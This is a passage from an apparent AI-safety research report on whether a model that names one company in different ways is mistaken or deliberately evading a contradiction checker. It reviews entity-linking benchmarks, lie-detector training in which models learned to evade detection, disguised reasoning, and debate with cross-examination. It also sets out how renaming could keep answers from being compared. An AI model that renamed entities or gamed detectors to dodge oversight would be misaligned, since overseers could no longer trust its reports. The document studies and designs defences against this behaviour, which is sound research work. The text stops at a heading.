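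The models' mistakes had different causes. DeepSeek mostly treated small discrepancies in a date of birth as real conflicts. Another model treated names with changed word order or typing errors as different, against the policy, and a third cleared people despite writing that they should be passed on. An overseer would therefore have trouble predicting one model's missed links from another's. The test also shows that results from small, old models go out of date quickly. Gemma-4-31b wrongly passed on only 7 of 1,653 innocent customers who had triggered an alert, whereas the much smaller Gemma-2-2b had accepted most of the false matches in the test by Gopal and colleagues. The tasks differ, and dates of birth help a great deal, but Gemma models clearly vary in how readily they accept a match.

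### Linking inside contradiction checkers

The tests so far give the checker the two names to compare. A contradiction checker has to find the names in text first, and its published scores usually combine missed links with other mistakes.

Zhyrko and colleagues' detector found all five planted conflicts during development but one of four afterwards. They had changed its linking rules three times while working on the first five. One change treated two sentences as the same clause if they matched word for word except for dates or time periods, so inconsistent names could no longer block a match. This works for legal documents that repeat standard wording, but a model writing freely would seldom repeat itself so exactly.

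At 95% confidence, one success in four is compatible with a true detection rate from about 1% to 81%, and five in five with any rate above 48%. These ranges overlap, so even the drop in detection between the two sets could be due to chance. Repeating the extraction three times does not reduce this uncertainty, because each run used the same four conflicts.

Another experiment in the same paper shows linking more clearly. To work out whether an employment claim was on time, the software had to connect a phrase in a statute, "effective date of termination", with an event that might appear in its notes on the case as "dismissal". It had usually extracted the right event but often failed to match it to the statute's phrase. After Zhyrko and colleagues added several rules, including a list of aliases based on the statutes' vocabulary, correct links rose from 6 of 10 to 12 of 14. If the software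 found no suitable event, or several that disagreed, it declined to answer and gave the reason, as it did in 14 of 28 runs. It would be useful for a contradiction checker to do the same. If it couldn't determine whether Larkfield Components was the Leeds valve supplier, it would report that uncertainty instead of reporting that the two statements were compatible.

CLASH, the system that Sami and colleagues tested on policy documents, gets much better overall scores. Its best F1 was 84.0 on the local government's policies, 86.9 on the university's regulations and 92.1 on a set of confidentiality agreements. Sami and colleagues compare these with a maximum of 34.0 for older methods, but the gap is smaller on the policy documents, where an older and much smaller model scored 61.1 and 46.9 when given the same candidate pairs as CLASH's judges.

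The surrounding text accounts for much of CLASH's success. When GPT-5.1 could also read the clauses around each pair, its F1 rose from 77.1 to 84.0 on the local government's policies and from 70.5 to 86.9 on the university's regulations. In both cases, the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms. The effect was most extreme with Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. Shown only the two clauses, Phi-4 called every candidate in the local government's policies a contradiction, including all 92 real ones. With context, it avoided nearly all the false alarms but also stopped flagging 27 of the real contradictions. As with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2b, the results depend heavily on how readily the model answers yes.

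Giving the judge tools to search for more evidence didn't help either. The best version with these tools scored 69.0 and 73.1. Sami and colleagues think this is partly because the extra text gave the model unrelated material it could use to explain away conflicts. This suggests that a checker needs the specific record that connects two names, and that giving it more to read in general may do harm.

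In *LegalWiz*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) generated 50 legal-style documents about a fictional aerospace company and planted contradictions within and across them. They tested how well a small language model trained on sentence pairs, GPT-4o, and a combination of the two detected the contradictions. The combination scored an F1 of 89.5 within a document but 70.9 across documents. They attribute the difficulty partly to shifts in context and to the way documents refer to entities.

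Across documents, though, GPT-4o's errors were mostly false alarms rather than missed links. It found 88.2% of the contradictions, more than it had found within documents, but only 31.9% of the pairs it flagged were real contradictions. It was instructed to consider whether two sentences made opposing claims about the same subject, but it saw only those sentences and often had no way to tell without the rest of either document. In one false alarm, the combined detector paired a warning that breaches of an agreement would lead to legal action with a clause letting a vendor disclose information after its contract had ended.

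The documents are synthetic and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between the two settings. Human reviewers also struggled. In a separate check of the generated documents, they noticed the planted contradictions in only 43% of cases.

### Names and descriptions in running text

Coreference researchers build programs that find every expression in a text that refers to something and link those that refer to the same thing. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a yearly competition that now covers 27 datasets in 19 languages. The main score averages three F1 measures, based on links, mentions and whole entities.

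| System | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CorPipeEnsemble | Seven specialised models combined | 77.11 |
| LLM-LatticeNLP | Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), trained for the task | 74.32 |
| Organisers' baseline | Older neural network | 54.54 |
| LLM-Landcore | Claude Haiku 4.5, given instructions and a few examples | 46.19 |

The gap between the best specialised system and the best large language model shrank from 13 points in 2025 to under 3. Even the winning system recovered only 82% of the links, while Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 48%.

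Claude Haiku 4.5's score does not mean that it fails to understand half of what it reads. It is one of Anthropic's smaller models, had no training for the task, and was not set up to mark subjects that some languages leave out, though several of the datasets count them. *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2025) suggests that language models have struggled with co-reference partly because datasets disagree about what counts as a mention and where it begins and ends. A model trained on the data can learn the conventions, but one working from a few examples has to guess them. An overseer who only needs to know which names refer to which company can ignore most of these conventions.

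The distance between mentions of an entity had a large effect on some systems. Two versions of Gemma 3 did almost equally well overall, but one scored about 15 points lower than the other on documents where mentions of the same entities were spread over the longest stretches of text. A good average on short texts therefore doesn't guarantee that a checker will keep track of a supplier through hundreds of pages.

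Within one document, the order of the sentences often shows that two names refer to the same entity. Novák and colleagues give the example of a text that calls Beethoven a revolutionary artist and continues, "The German composer changed the course of music". Anyone reading the two sentences together would understand that the composer is Beethoven, but the second sentence alone in another file could equally be about Bach.

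*Piecing Together Cross-Document Coreference Resolution Datasets* (Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues, 2026) examines this harder version of the task in 12 English datasets. It uses a deliberately simple program that links two expressions whenever their main words are the same, apart from grammatical endings. On ECB+, the collection of news articles that most researchers in this area use, the program scored about 61 for events. Its score fell to about 28 on a version of ECB+ in which GPT-4 had reworded the descriptions of events as metaphors, without changing which event each one referred to. The rewording fairly clearly caused the drop, because the program's score for people, places and other entities hardly changed, from 59.8 to 59.5.

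This is one of the few tests in which someone deliberately changed the wording without changing the facts. It shows how much of the linking in a standard benchmark depends on repeated words. The program doesn't use the meanings of words, so the test doesn't show how well a current language model would do. The performance of the language models used as judges in CLASH fell less when Sami and colleagues reworded one side of a contradiction.

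ECB+ is one of the least varied of the 12 datasets. Across its articles, each person, thing or event mentioned more than once goes by an average of 2.6 different main words, compared with 6.0 in a collection of political news that includes slanted descriptions. The simple program scored only about 30 for events in that collection, nearly as low as on the metaphors. A system developed on ECB+ has therefore had little exposure to the varied names that ordinary journalists use, let alone names chosen to mislead.

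## When answers change with the name, is it ignorance or evasion?

The model under review can also fail to recognize that two names refer to the same entity. If it doesn't connect Larkfield Components with the Leeds valve supplier, it can contradict itself about the company without intending to evade oversight. A deliberately evasive model would write the same two sentences, so an overseer can't tell from the contradiction alone whether the model was evading.

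### The same fact under another name

Language models often give different answers when only the name in a question changes. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They built a dataset called RedirectQA from Wikidata facts and Wikipedia's redirects, the pages that take a reader who types "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. The dataset has 15,888 pairs of questions about 14,672 facts, such as a person's occupation or place of birth. In each pair, one question uses the title of the Wikipedia article and the other uses an alternative name.

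Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ but said that Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, is an actor. Sometimes the model did better with the less official name. It answered that José García Castro plays baseball, but correctly gave football as the sport of Pepillo II, who is the same man.

Nishida and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and 12 open models with up to about 32 billion parameters. For some pairs of names, each model answered correctly under one name and wrongly under the other. Larger models were often more consistent than smaller ones from the same family. Spelling variants, such as a missing accent or full stop, changed the answers least. Aliases and abbreviations changed them more, and initials such as "NYT" were especially difficult. The pattern was much the same when the researchers reworded the questions.

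An earlier pilot tested Pythia-12B on 14,489 pairs based on PopQA, a different set of questions. The model was right under both names in 4,285 pairs, wrong under both in 6,775, and right under only one in the other 3,429, or 23.7%. That last figure probably understates how often its answers changed, because two different wrong answers counted as consistent.

The disagreements were also lopsided. Pythia-12B was right only under the article's title in 2,821 pairs (82% of the disagreements) and only under the alternative name in 608. Nothing in the test gave the model a reason to prefer one answer, so an overseer can't assume that innocent disagreements will split evenly.

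Nishida and colleagues also looked at how often each name appeared in the text used to train some of the models. Accuracy tended to be higher for names that appeared more often. It was also higher for people and things that appeared often under any name, even after allowing for the frequency of the name in the question. The correlations were weak, but they suggest that a fact learned under one name becomes partly available under others, so knowing that two names refer to the same thing may be a matter of degree.

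Models' internal activity provides similar evidence. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) recorded the activity of five models as they read names in about 160,000 sentences for *On Entity Identification in Language Models*. They checked whether mentions of the same entity produced similar activity and mentions of different entities produced different activity. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.66 and 0.8 when entities went by varied names. Scores were noticeably lower when an entity's names had little in common. For the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5.

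In that model, the grouping was clearest a quarter of the way through the layers and weaker in later ones. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the later layers may interfere with it as they predict the next word. If so, a model could represent two names as one entity internally without fully using that link in its answers.

The researchers also had Llama-2 7B complete sentences such as "[X] was founded in" for 40 organisations, using several names for each. On average, 71% of the completions matched the most common one when an organisation's names resembled each other, and 39% when they didn't. This is a small test of an old model, and current models presumably do better with well-known organisations. But they can't have learned from public text that a particular firm calls Larkfield "vendor 4471". They have to work that out from the firm's documents, and may fail to.

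### Incompatible beliefs without irrationality

Philosophers have discussed this kind of mistake since Gottlob Frege raised it in 1892. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* (2000) explains Frege's puzzle with the story of Lois Lane, who believes that Superman is strong and that her colleague Clark Kent is not. These beliefs can't both be true, because Superman is Clark Kent. But Lois doesn't know that, so it seems wrong to call her irrational.

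In a similar example from Saul Kripke, Pierre hears in France that "Londres" is pretty, later moves to an ugly part of London, and concludes that "London" is not pretty, without realising that the two names refer to the same city. Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, quotes Kripke's diagnosis that Pierre "lacks information, not logical acumen". Lewis describes a possible world in which everything Pierre believes is true. In that world, the city he heard about in France was Bristol, beautified and renamed, and London had fallen into decay.

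Lewis was analysing reports of belief, but his method suggests a test for AI models. If a model believes that Larkfield Components and the Leeds valve supplier are two companies, all its answers should be true in some possible world where they are two companies. For example, the model would count them as two suppliers and give each its own total for the year's spending. If it instead combines the payments to both into one supplier's total, its answers no longer fit such a world, and ignorance becomes a poor explanation for why they change with the name.

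Even a model that knows that two names are linked may vary them innocently. *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (2025), a study of the names security companies give hacker groups, found that a single company often has several names for one group. For example, Mandiant has used "UNC2630", "TEMP.BOTTLE" and "APT5" for what it treats as linked activity. Some of these names are temporary, and others reflect new information or a new classification system. A model summarising Mandiant's reports could easily copy all three.

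*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) counts a wrong answer as a lie only if the speaker knows the right one. By the same reasoning, a change of name can be deliberate evasion only if the model knows that both names refer to the same thing. The overseer also needs evidence that the choice of name depended on whether someone would compare the answers, because a model that knows the names are equivalent may still have copied them from its sources.

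### Reasons for and against deliberate renaming

Suppose a developer trains a model with a penalty for every contradiction a checker reports. The model can avoid the penalty by giving answers that agree, or by giving answers that the checker never compares. The checker reports no contradictions in either case, so the penalty alone doesn't favour honesty. This argument about incentives doesn't establish which behaviour training would produce.

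Renaming is worthwhile only if the model also gains from giving incompatible answers in different places. If the model only had to hide Larkfield's missing inspection, it could claim everywhere that the inspection took place, and a consistency check would find nothing wrong. But a purchasing manager could reward the model for reporting that suppliers have passed inspection, while a safety officer rewards it for finding suppliers that haven't. A model that learns to satisfy both will contradict itself, and will earn more reward if nobody notices. Human debaters, too, have used unclear terms to avoid being held to an earlier answer.

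Experiments have found related behaviour. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes cases in which a reasoning model relied on a hint described in the prompt as coming from unauthorised access to an answer key, then called it only "the given information" in its visible answer. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) found that penalising a model for certain reasoning can teach it to disguise that reasoning. Neither paper tested whether a model uses different names to keep its answers from being compared.

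Evasion also faces practical obstacles. The model has to know that the names refer to the same entity and have some idea whether the checker knows this too. It then has to remember which version of events goes with which name. This is fairly easy within one document, where the model can reread what it has written, but much harder across separate conversations with no shared memory, because a copy answering the second question can't see which name the first copy used. Copies with the same documents might independently match names to versions in the same way, so separating them doesn't rule out coordination, but one slip would put both versions under the same name.

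These obstacles matter less if the behaviour is a habit produced by training. If answers with varied names happen to be penalised less often, training will make them more common, whether or not the model reasons about the checker. The habit would probably be less precise than a plan and would leave some contradictions under a single name. But the checker would still miss many contradictions between answers that use different names, and the developer might think that training had made the model more consistent.

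Careful renaming across many conversations seems unlikely in a model that has never had a reason to do it. The risk is more serious when a developer trains a model against a checker that often fails to connect different names for the same entity.

### What training against lie detectors shows

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a model against a contradiction checker and then examines the names it uses. The closest evidence comes from training with lie detectors, where a model can also either become honest or learn to avoid detection.

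In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. Their training data had about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful answer and one that contradicted information given earlier in the conversation. They simulated human labellers who preferred the deceptive answer unless the detector flagged it. An undetected lie scored 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1.

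The results depended heavily on the detector and the training method. In one method, the model learned from scores on its own answers. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of the lies in the training data, this method produced models that were deceptive in over 85% of their responses. When the detector caught 95%, the figure fell to 8%. A second method, in which the model learned from fixed pairs of answers, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong enough penalty for moving away from an honest earlier version of the model also brought deception close to zero.

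The 70% figure is surprisingly high. If the detector caught a share d of all lies at random, the average score for lying would be

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d.

This is higher than the 1 point for telling the truth only when d is below one third. At 70%, lying would score −0.1 on average, so training should strongly favor honesty. The likely explanation is that detection wasn't random. A model that tries out its own answers can learn which lies the detector misses and produce more of those. Similarly, a checker that links 70% of ordinary aliases might link far fewer of the aliases used by a model trained against it.

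This comparison is limited because a lie detector reads the model's internal activity, whereas a contradiction checker usually reads only its text. The labellers in the experiment also actively preferred lies, and real labellers may not. The models were small, with at most eight billion parameters.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with much larger models, with encouraging results. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses for a model with one billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. Larger models learned more accurately what the labellers preferred, which could have made them better at exploiting the detector's mistakes, but they also started out more honest, and this apparently mattered more. Still, 14% is a lot, and the trend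 was less certain with weaker detectors.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that a detector can raise far more false alarms on text unlike its training data. At its most sensitive settings, a detector they trained on other models' answers flagged more than half of the truthful answers from an eight-billion-parameter model. A contradiction checker tuned on one firm's records might similarly raise more false alarms on another's, and a developer who used it in training would then penalise honest answers.

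Cundy and Gleave advise developers to keep a separate monitor out of training and use it afterwards to check whether the model has adapted to the training monitor. This advice carries over well to names. A developer could give a contradiction checker a random half of a list of known aliases during training, then the full list afterwards. If training has made the model generally more consistent, contradictions should have fallen about as much for the withheld aliases as for the others. If they have fallen only where the checker could link the names, the model has probably learned to avoid comparison. The random choice matters because the withheld aliases might otherwise be harder for the model to recognise.

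### Testing what the model knows

After training, an overseer who finds a contradiction has to infer its cause from the model's answers. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes two signs that separate deception from ordinary mistakes: the model contradicts its own correct answer to a simpler question, and its errors consistently go in one direction.

Their example is the question of which company developed the first commercial microprocessor. A model that answers "Intel" when asked neutrally, but always "AMD" when the user mentions being a loyal AMD customer, shows both signs. If it answers "AMD" every time, it is probably just mistaken. If its answers vary without any pattern, it is probably guessing.

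Their experiment used invented people and rules about who could contact whom, so that models couldn't rely on facts from training. A model had to decide whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. The first score was the probability of getting a long question wrong while getting a shorter, related question right in the same conversation:

δ = Pr(long question wrong and short question right).

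The second compared the model's accuracy on questions of equal difficulty whose correct answers were yes and no:

ρ = log [Pr(correct when the answer is yes) / Pr(correct when the answer is no)].

A ρ near zero means the errors have no particular direction. The researchers also asked every question in a logically reversed form and combined the results, so that a preference for the word "yes" would cancel out. For most of the 16 models they tested, both scores rose as the questions became more difficult.

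Wu and colleagues treat high scores on both measures as strong evidence of deception, which seems to overstate what the scores show. A model that can solve short chains but not long ones, and assumes a long chain is complete whenever it gets lost, would also score high on both. Reversing the question would not remove this assumption. An overseer can still use the two measures, but needs to compare the direction of the errors with what the same model does when it has nothing to gain.

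In the Larkfield case, the simpler question is whether Larkfield Components is the Leeds valve supplier. The overseer should ask a fresh copy of the model that has the same documents but a task in which inspections don't matter. A copy without the documents might be unable to make the link, and a copy defending its earlier review might have a reason to deny it.

The MASK benchmark's method can make the answer more reliable. Ren and colleagues ask the model their neutral question three times, and add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. If the answers disagree or the model doesn't seem to have the information, they record that it has no belief and don't count the case as a lie. They also avoid prompts that supply new evidence, since these could change the belief they are trying to measure. An overseer asking about Larkfield should likewise not show the model the order confirmation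 that connects the two names, but could ask indirectly which town Larkfield's invoices come from.

The overseer should also ask about pairs of names that refer to different things, because a model that answers yes to every pair isn't distinguishing true links from false ones. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B directly about pairs of names, it affirmed 33.4% of the true pairs and about 29% of the false ones, so its answers barely distinguished the two. Some of the false pairs were hard, with only one letter changed. Newer models should do better, but the overseer can test the model in question beforehand.

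A model's denial that two names refer to the same entity is weaker evidence than an affirmation. Pythia-12B affirmed only 30.5% of true pairs that differed in spelling, even though spelling changes affected models' answers to factual questions less than any other kind of change. Qwen2.5-7B's scores for yes and no showed that it could also distinguish many names that it wrongly said belonged to different people. A model can therefore deny a link that still influences its answers, and a deceptive model might deny one on purpose.

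It therefore helps to look at what the model does in other tasks. If a copy of the model combines the payments to Larkfield and the Leeds supplier when calculating discounts, it evidently treats them as one company. A deceptive model would have less reason to hide the link there, since leaving it out would make the calculation wrong. The overseer should also check when the model could have learned of the link. If it opened the order confirmation only after writing the first statement about Larkfield, ignorance remains a good explanation for that statement.

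These tests can establish knowledge, but a model that knows the link may still have copied the names from its sources or failed to connect them while writing. The direction of the errors helps to separate these cases from evasion:

| Evidence | Model doesn't know the link | Model knows the link but varies names innocently | Model varies names to avoid comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms the link when nothing depends on it | Rarely | Usually | Usually |
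| Uses the link in unrelated tasks | Rarely | Usually | Usually |
| Errors favour the model | As often as when nothing is at stake | As often as when nothing is at stake | More often than when nothing is at stake |

### Nine disagreements out of ten

An invented case illustrates how much the direction of errors can reveal. A model reviews a firm's purchases, and its training has rewarded it when the firm approves them. The overseer finds ten suppliers about which the model gave incompatible answers under different names. Each time, the model put one answer in the summary that managers use to decide on approval and the other in an appendix. A disagreement favours the model if the answer in the summary is the one that supports approval, as it is for nine of the ten suppliers.

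Suppose that an innocent model's disagreements would favour it half the time, and an evasive model's 90% of the time. If the ten cases are independent, the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable this result is under the two explanations, is

(0.9⁹ × 0.1) / (0.5⁹ × 0.5) ≈ 40.

The result is about 40 times as likely if the model is evading comparison as if it is not. The probability of evasion also depends on how likely it seemed beforehand. If the overseer gave it a 1% chance, the odds were 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 40 gives odds of 40 to 99, or a probability of about 29%. That is a large increase, but innocent explanations remain more likely. Starting from 0.1% would give about 4%, and from 10%, about 82%.

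The answer depends even more on the assumed rates:

| Favourable rate if innocent | Favourable rate if evasive | Likelihood ratio | Probability of evasion, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 40 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 12 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 9.4 | 8.6% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 9.6 | 8.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.4% |

Assuming a more thorough evader, with a rate of 0.99, weakens the case for evasion, because such a model would seldom produce an unfavourable disagreement. A rate of 0.9 fits nine out of ten best, so an overseer who chose it after seeing the results would exaggerate the evidence. If the overseer treated every rate between 0.5 and 1 as equally likely for an evasive model, the likelihood ratio would be about 19 and the probability of evasion about 16%.

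The rate for an innocent model matters most, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is 0.5. In the pilot by Nishida and colleagues, 82% of disagreements went the same way because the model knew more under the main name. Something similar could happen in the purchasing review. Suppliers' brochures use their full names and contain mostly good news, while the firm's complaint records use vendor numbers. A model that doesn't connect the two might fill its summary with good news from the brochures and leave the complaints in the appendix. Most of its disagreements would then favour approval, even though it had no intention to mislead.

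The overseer can measure this rate instead of assuming it, by having fresh copies of the model review the same documents with instructions that reward finding problems or make approval irrelevant. If about 80% of their disagreements still put the good news in the summary, nine out of ten in the original review is hardly suspicious. If the share falls to about half, the original result is much harder to explain innocently. However, a preference for approval that comes from training might survive the change of instructions, which would raise the measured rate and make evasion look less likely than it is.

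The ten cases also need to be independent, so it matters that they concern different suppliers. Ten disagreements about Larkfield could all come from one missed link. If the disagreements came from only three separate mistakes, all favouring the model, the likelihood ratio would be about 5.8 and the probability of evasion under 6%. The overseer should also decide which answers count as favourable before seeing which names the model used, so that knowing the names doesn't influence the count.

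Collecting more cases helps only if the assumed rates are roughly right. If another ten suppliers produced the same nine-to-one split, the probability of evasion would rise to 94% under the original assumptions. But if an innocent model's disagreements would favour it 80% of the time, all 20 cases would raise the probability of evasion only from 1% to about 2%. Running the control task first is therefore likely to be a better use of the overseer's time than looking for more disagreements.

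## How does cross-examination fix what a name refers to?

Inferring a motive from a pattern of disagreements takes many cases and a careful control. An overseer can also make the model commit to one meaning for a single statement, before the model can predict which meaning will suit it later. Researchers developed this method, called cross-examination, for debates between AI systems.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems by having them argue. The systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. A judge who couldn't answer a hard question alone might still recognise a mistake once the opposing system points it out.

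*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates that a team at OpenAI ran in 2019 with human experts in place of AI systems. One expert argued for the right answer to a tricky physics problem and the other for a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate. The early free-text debates didn't work reliably, even when capable judges spent about an hour on them. A dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or go back to the most convincing part of the argument.

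Making the debaters focus on one claim at a time exposed another problem. The dishonest debater could reinterpret the words of a claim to suit whichever part was under attack. The judge couldn't simply punish ambiguity, because even an honest debater can't define an unfamiliar concept precisely in 250 characters.

### One disputed claim at a time

The rules that Barnes and colleagues considered most promising work like this:

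1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Both write an argument at the same time, made of two to four smaller claims and no longer than 250 characters.
2. Each debater adds objections to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections it has received.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round. To make the test harder, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose which.
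5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides who won the last round. That debater wins the whole debate.

The judge therefore only has to settle one small claim. Barnes and colleagues also tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. The judge can then decide the debate on strong evidence that a debater has lied or misled, and can accept anything both debaters agree on.

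A debater can cross-examine its opponent instead of making an argument. It picks one of the opponent's earlier claims, objections or answers and writes a question of up to 200 characters about it. The question goes to a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing that text. The debater can ask several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.

A copy of the debater from round two has to explain what it meant without any information about later rounds. If the debater itself has to explain this in round five, it has information about which part of its case is in trouble and can pick a meaning that protects that part.

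Such copies of a language model are easy to make. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) suggests either running the same model several times or removing the earlier messages of the debate from its context. For human debaters, Barnes and colleagues devised a substitute in which each debater has a partner who leaves the room. If one side suspects that an answer was tailored to later events, the other side's partner returns, reads the debate only up to the earlier round and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then reads both answers and guesses which came from the returning partner. A correct guess wins the debate, since it suggests that the original answer depended on what came later. Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this version.

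### How many primes are there up to 10?

In their first example, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, while the honest debater says eight. The dispute soon narrows to the primes up to 10. There are four (2, 3, 5 and 7), but the dishonest debater claims five, arguing that there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10.

Each of these smaller claims is true on some reading. The primes between 0 and 5 are 2, 3 and 5 if the range includes 5, and the primes between 5 and 10 are 5 and 7 if that range also includes 5. Using both readings counts 5 twice, and a dishonest debater can hide this by defending each claim separately, on whichever reading makes it true.

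The honest debater therefore asks a copy of the opponent what "between 5 and 10" means, in terms of the signs <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and no greater than 10. This leaves only 7 in the second range, so the claim that it contains two primes is false. No other answer would have saved the argument:

| Which range includes 5? | Primes in the first range | Primes in the second range | What goes wrong |
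|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 2 | The total counts 5 twice |
| Only the first | 3 | 1 | The second claim is false |
| Only the second | 2 | 2 | The first claim is false |
| Neither | 2 | 1 | Both claims are false |

The honest debater only needs the opponent to choose one meaning for the name before the two sides decide which claim to argue about, and doesn't need to know in advance which meaning that will be.

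### What sinks when the air escapes?

The second example comes from the physics debates. An iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. One debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases because the ice settles lower. But the ice now takes up space below the waterline that the air took up before, so the water in the tub doesn't have to rise. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, an increase in its displacement would make the water rise, but its displacement doesn't increase.

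The debater argues that the iceberg's displacement increases, and that if its displacement increases, the water spills over. The first step is true if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, and the second is true if it means the ice and the air. When the opponent attacks one step, the debater can switch to the meaning that makes that step true. The opponent can try to explain the switch to the judge, but Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably.

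With cross-examination, the honest debater asks a copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" referred to ice and air or only to ice. If the copies consistently answer "only ice", the honest debater attacks the step from X to Y. If they consistently answer "both", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes rather than sinking.

If the copies disagree, the honest debater can show the judge two incompatible answers. If a copy refuses to answer or objects that neither option is right, the honest debater can rephrase the question to address the objection. If the copy is still evasive, the honest debater can quote its reply to the judge, though Barnes and colleagues say only that they hope this will work. But a debater who won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on that claim later, because the opponent can show the judge the refusal.

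Asking several times makes it difficult to get by with random answers. Suppose each copy independently says "ice and air" with probability p and "only ice" otherwise. The chance that m questions produce both answers is

1 − pᵐ − (1 − p)ᵐ.

With ten questions, the chance of getting conflicting answers is 99.8% if the copies are evenly split between two answers, and 65% if they give one answer nine times out of ten. If they give one answer 99 times out of 100, the chance is only about 10%, but in that case the debater has in effect committed to one meaning.

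By the same calculation, an honest debater whose copies misread the question one time in ten will give at least one stray answer in 65% of sets of ten, and the rules let the opponent show the judge only that answer. An overseer could avoid much of this problem by showing the judge all ten answers, since a nine-to-one split looks very different from five-to-five.

Barnes and colleagues also let debaters label pieces of text. A debater can assign the label (3) to a statement, write "(3) implies (4)" to save space, and later have the label expanded into the original words. The judge can trust that the expansion is accurate. Labels stop a debater from misquoting a claim or quietly rewording it, and they let a questioner refer to one specific use of "the iceberg". But a label fixes only the words, so someone still has to ask what "the iceberg" means in statement (3).

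### Numbered bits of numbered states

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, also gives a reason to expect cross-examination to help. Barnes and colleagues argue that cross-examination raises the power of debate from the class PSPACE to the class NEXP.

PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NEXP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. Such a proof can be exponentially long, far too long for a judge to read or a debater to write out. NEXP includes everything in PSPACE and is generally thought to be larger.

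Irving and colleagues showed that two perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE before a judge with limited time. Ordinary debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer could find the best moves by trying possible debates one after another, with only enough memory for one transcript at a time.

The limit is easiest to see with a long computation, say one of 2⁴⁰ steps, or about a trillion. A dishonest debater gives the wrong final state of the computer and claims what state it was in halfway through. At least one half must then contain a mistake. The honest debater picks a half that does, the dishonest one gives the state in the middle of it, and so on. After 40 halvings, only one step remains, and the judge can check it.

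This works if each state is short enough to write down. If the states are longer than the whole transcript, a debater can only describe them, and many states may fit one description. After a couple of rounds, the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch may all be ambiguous. An enormous number of readings of the middle state can then make the first half correct, and an enormous number can make the second half correct, without any reading doing both. As with the iceberg, the dishonest debater can defend either half, and no practical number of clarifying questions will settle which reading is meant.

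Cross-examination avoids this problem by letting the honest debater ask copies from the start of the debate, "What is bit i of state k?", where a bit is a single 0 or 1. If the copies give the same answer to each such question more than half the time, those answers define one exact state for every step, even though nobody has written the states out. The honest debater can use the answers to find the half that contains the mistake and eventually the single faulty step. If the dishonest debater accepts the copies' bits at that step, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If it gives different bits, the honest debater can quote a copy that contradicts it.

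The same method can hold a debater to one version of an exponentially long proof, which allows debate to solve problems in NEXP. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, describes the weakness this removes as path-dependent lying, in which a debater claims that something is true in one line of argument and false in another. If the opponent can erase the debater's memory of the current line and ask again, the debater does better to give the same answer in every line.

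However, the proof assumes that everyone agrees on what the question is about. The numbering ensures this, because "bit 7 of state 412" refers to the same place in the computation whoever mentions it. That place has no aliases, and nobody can later claim to have meant bit 7 of a different state 412. The copies might still lie about the bit's value. Purchasing records have no equivalent of this numbering unless someone provides one, such as an entity register.

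More recent theory also relies on numbering. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses "cross-examination" for a simpler procedure, in which one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other either accepts it or points to one faulty step. The judge reads the number of that step, its claimed result and its two inputs. This takes at most log₂ s + 3 bits for a computation with s steps, or 23 bits for about a million steps. The judge would need to read more if it also had to work out which step the second debater meant.

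### Two names for one company

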